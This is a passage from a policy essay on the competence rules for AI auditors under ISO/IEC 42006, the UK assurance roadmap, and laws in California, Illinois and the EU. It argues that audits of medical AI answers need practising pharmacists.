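The hospitals' design does not depend on an official qualification for auditors, because rules on auditors' competence are new and mostly concern other kinds of audit. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006:2025 covers organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO (2025) describes the standard as an addition to the general one for certification bodies. It sets out generic and specific requirements for technical competence, and includes provisions on demonstrating knowledge and experience and on using outside technical experts (ISO/IEC, 2025). BSI's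 *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the British edition, presents specific competence criteria as necessary because the certification market is new.

A certifier could therefore bring in a pharmacist. But the certificate would cover how the company manages its AI, and a well-managed company can still sell an assistant that gets too many drug interactions wrong.

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered certifying audit methods and accrediting firms, but decided to begin by building a profession of individual auditors, with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that all audit roles require specialist knowledge of different sectors. Audit firms mostly train their own staff because courses are expensive and have little practical use.

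The finding on sector knowledge nearly requires expertise in the field, but someone can know the health sector without knowing how apixaban interacts with diclofenac. The roadmap doesn't explain how to test either kind of knowledge. According to techUK's *One year on* (2026), a consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for IT, was still working on the code and the skills framework in September 2026, and the sector had "no agreed competency framework".

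The roadmap cites the UK Cyber Security Council as a successful scheme, which combines a general standard with recognised specialisms. Medical AI could become such a specialism, but few pharmacists will qualify in a second profession for a week of marking answers. It would be more practical to require audit firms to hire practising pharmacists and publish how they performed on a test.

California comes closest to defining a qualified evaluator. A law signed on 9 September 2026 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation has "personnel with sufficient technical expertise", but the law doesn't specify the field. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies,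 but need not include physicians, lawyers or other specialists. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored the law, calls the framework voluntary.

A second California law sets up a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered AI audit". The official digest describes fees, independence requirements and a way to report misconduct, but mentions no test of competence. GovBuddy's text of the first law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to the register, the hospitals' pharmacists probably wouldn't need to join it.

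In Illinois, the largest AI developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of the most advanced models. These audits check whether a company has complied with the act's rules on catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. They don't cover ordinary mistakes about medicines. The act also requires the report to list everyone who took part and the lead auditor to sign it. Both requirements could be useful in accuracy audits.

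Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors, so the act "describes a profession that does not exist". They run an AI assurance company and would benefit from such a profession, but they are right that the act provides for none of the three.

European officials have gone further by calling for subject knowledge. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, proposes scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have "domain expertise" as well as skill in evaluation, but this applies only to assessing the systemic risks of the most powerful models.

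Other American lawmakers are at an earlier stage. The Virginia General Assembly (2026) ordered a study of whether to set up a framework for verification organisations, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists a draft bill in the US House of Representatives that would require these organisations to have a licence.

A firm with no pharmacist, lawyer or historian on its staff could probably satisfy the rules in both California and Illinois. California's agency can still change that when it writes its criteria. It could require anyone auditing answers in a specialist field to name the practitioners who marked the answers and publish the share of planted errors those practitioners caught.
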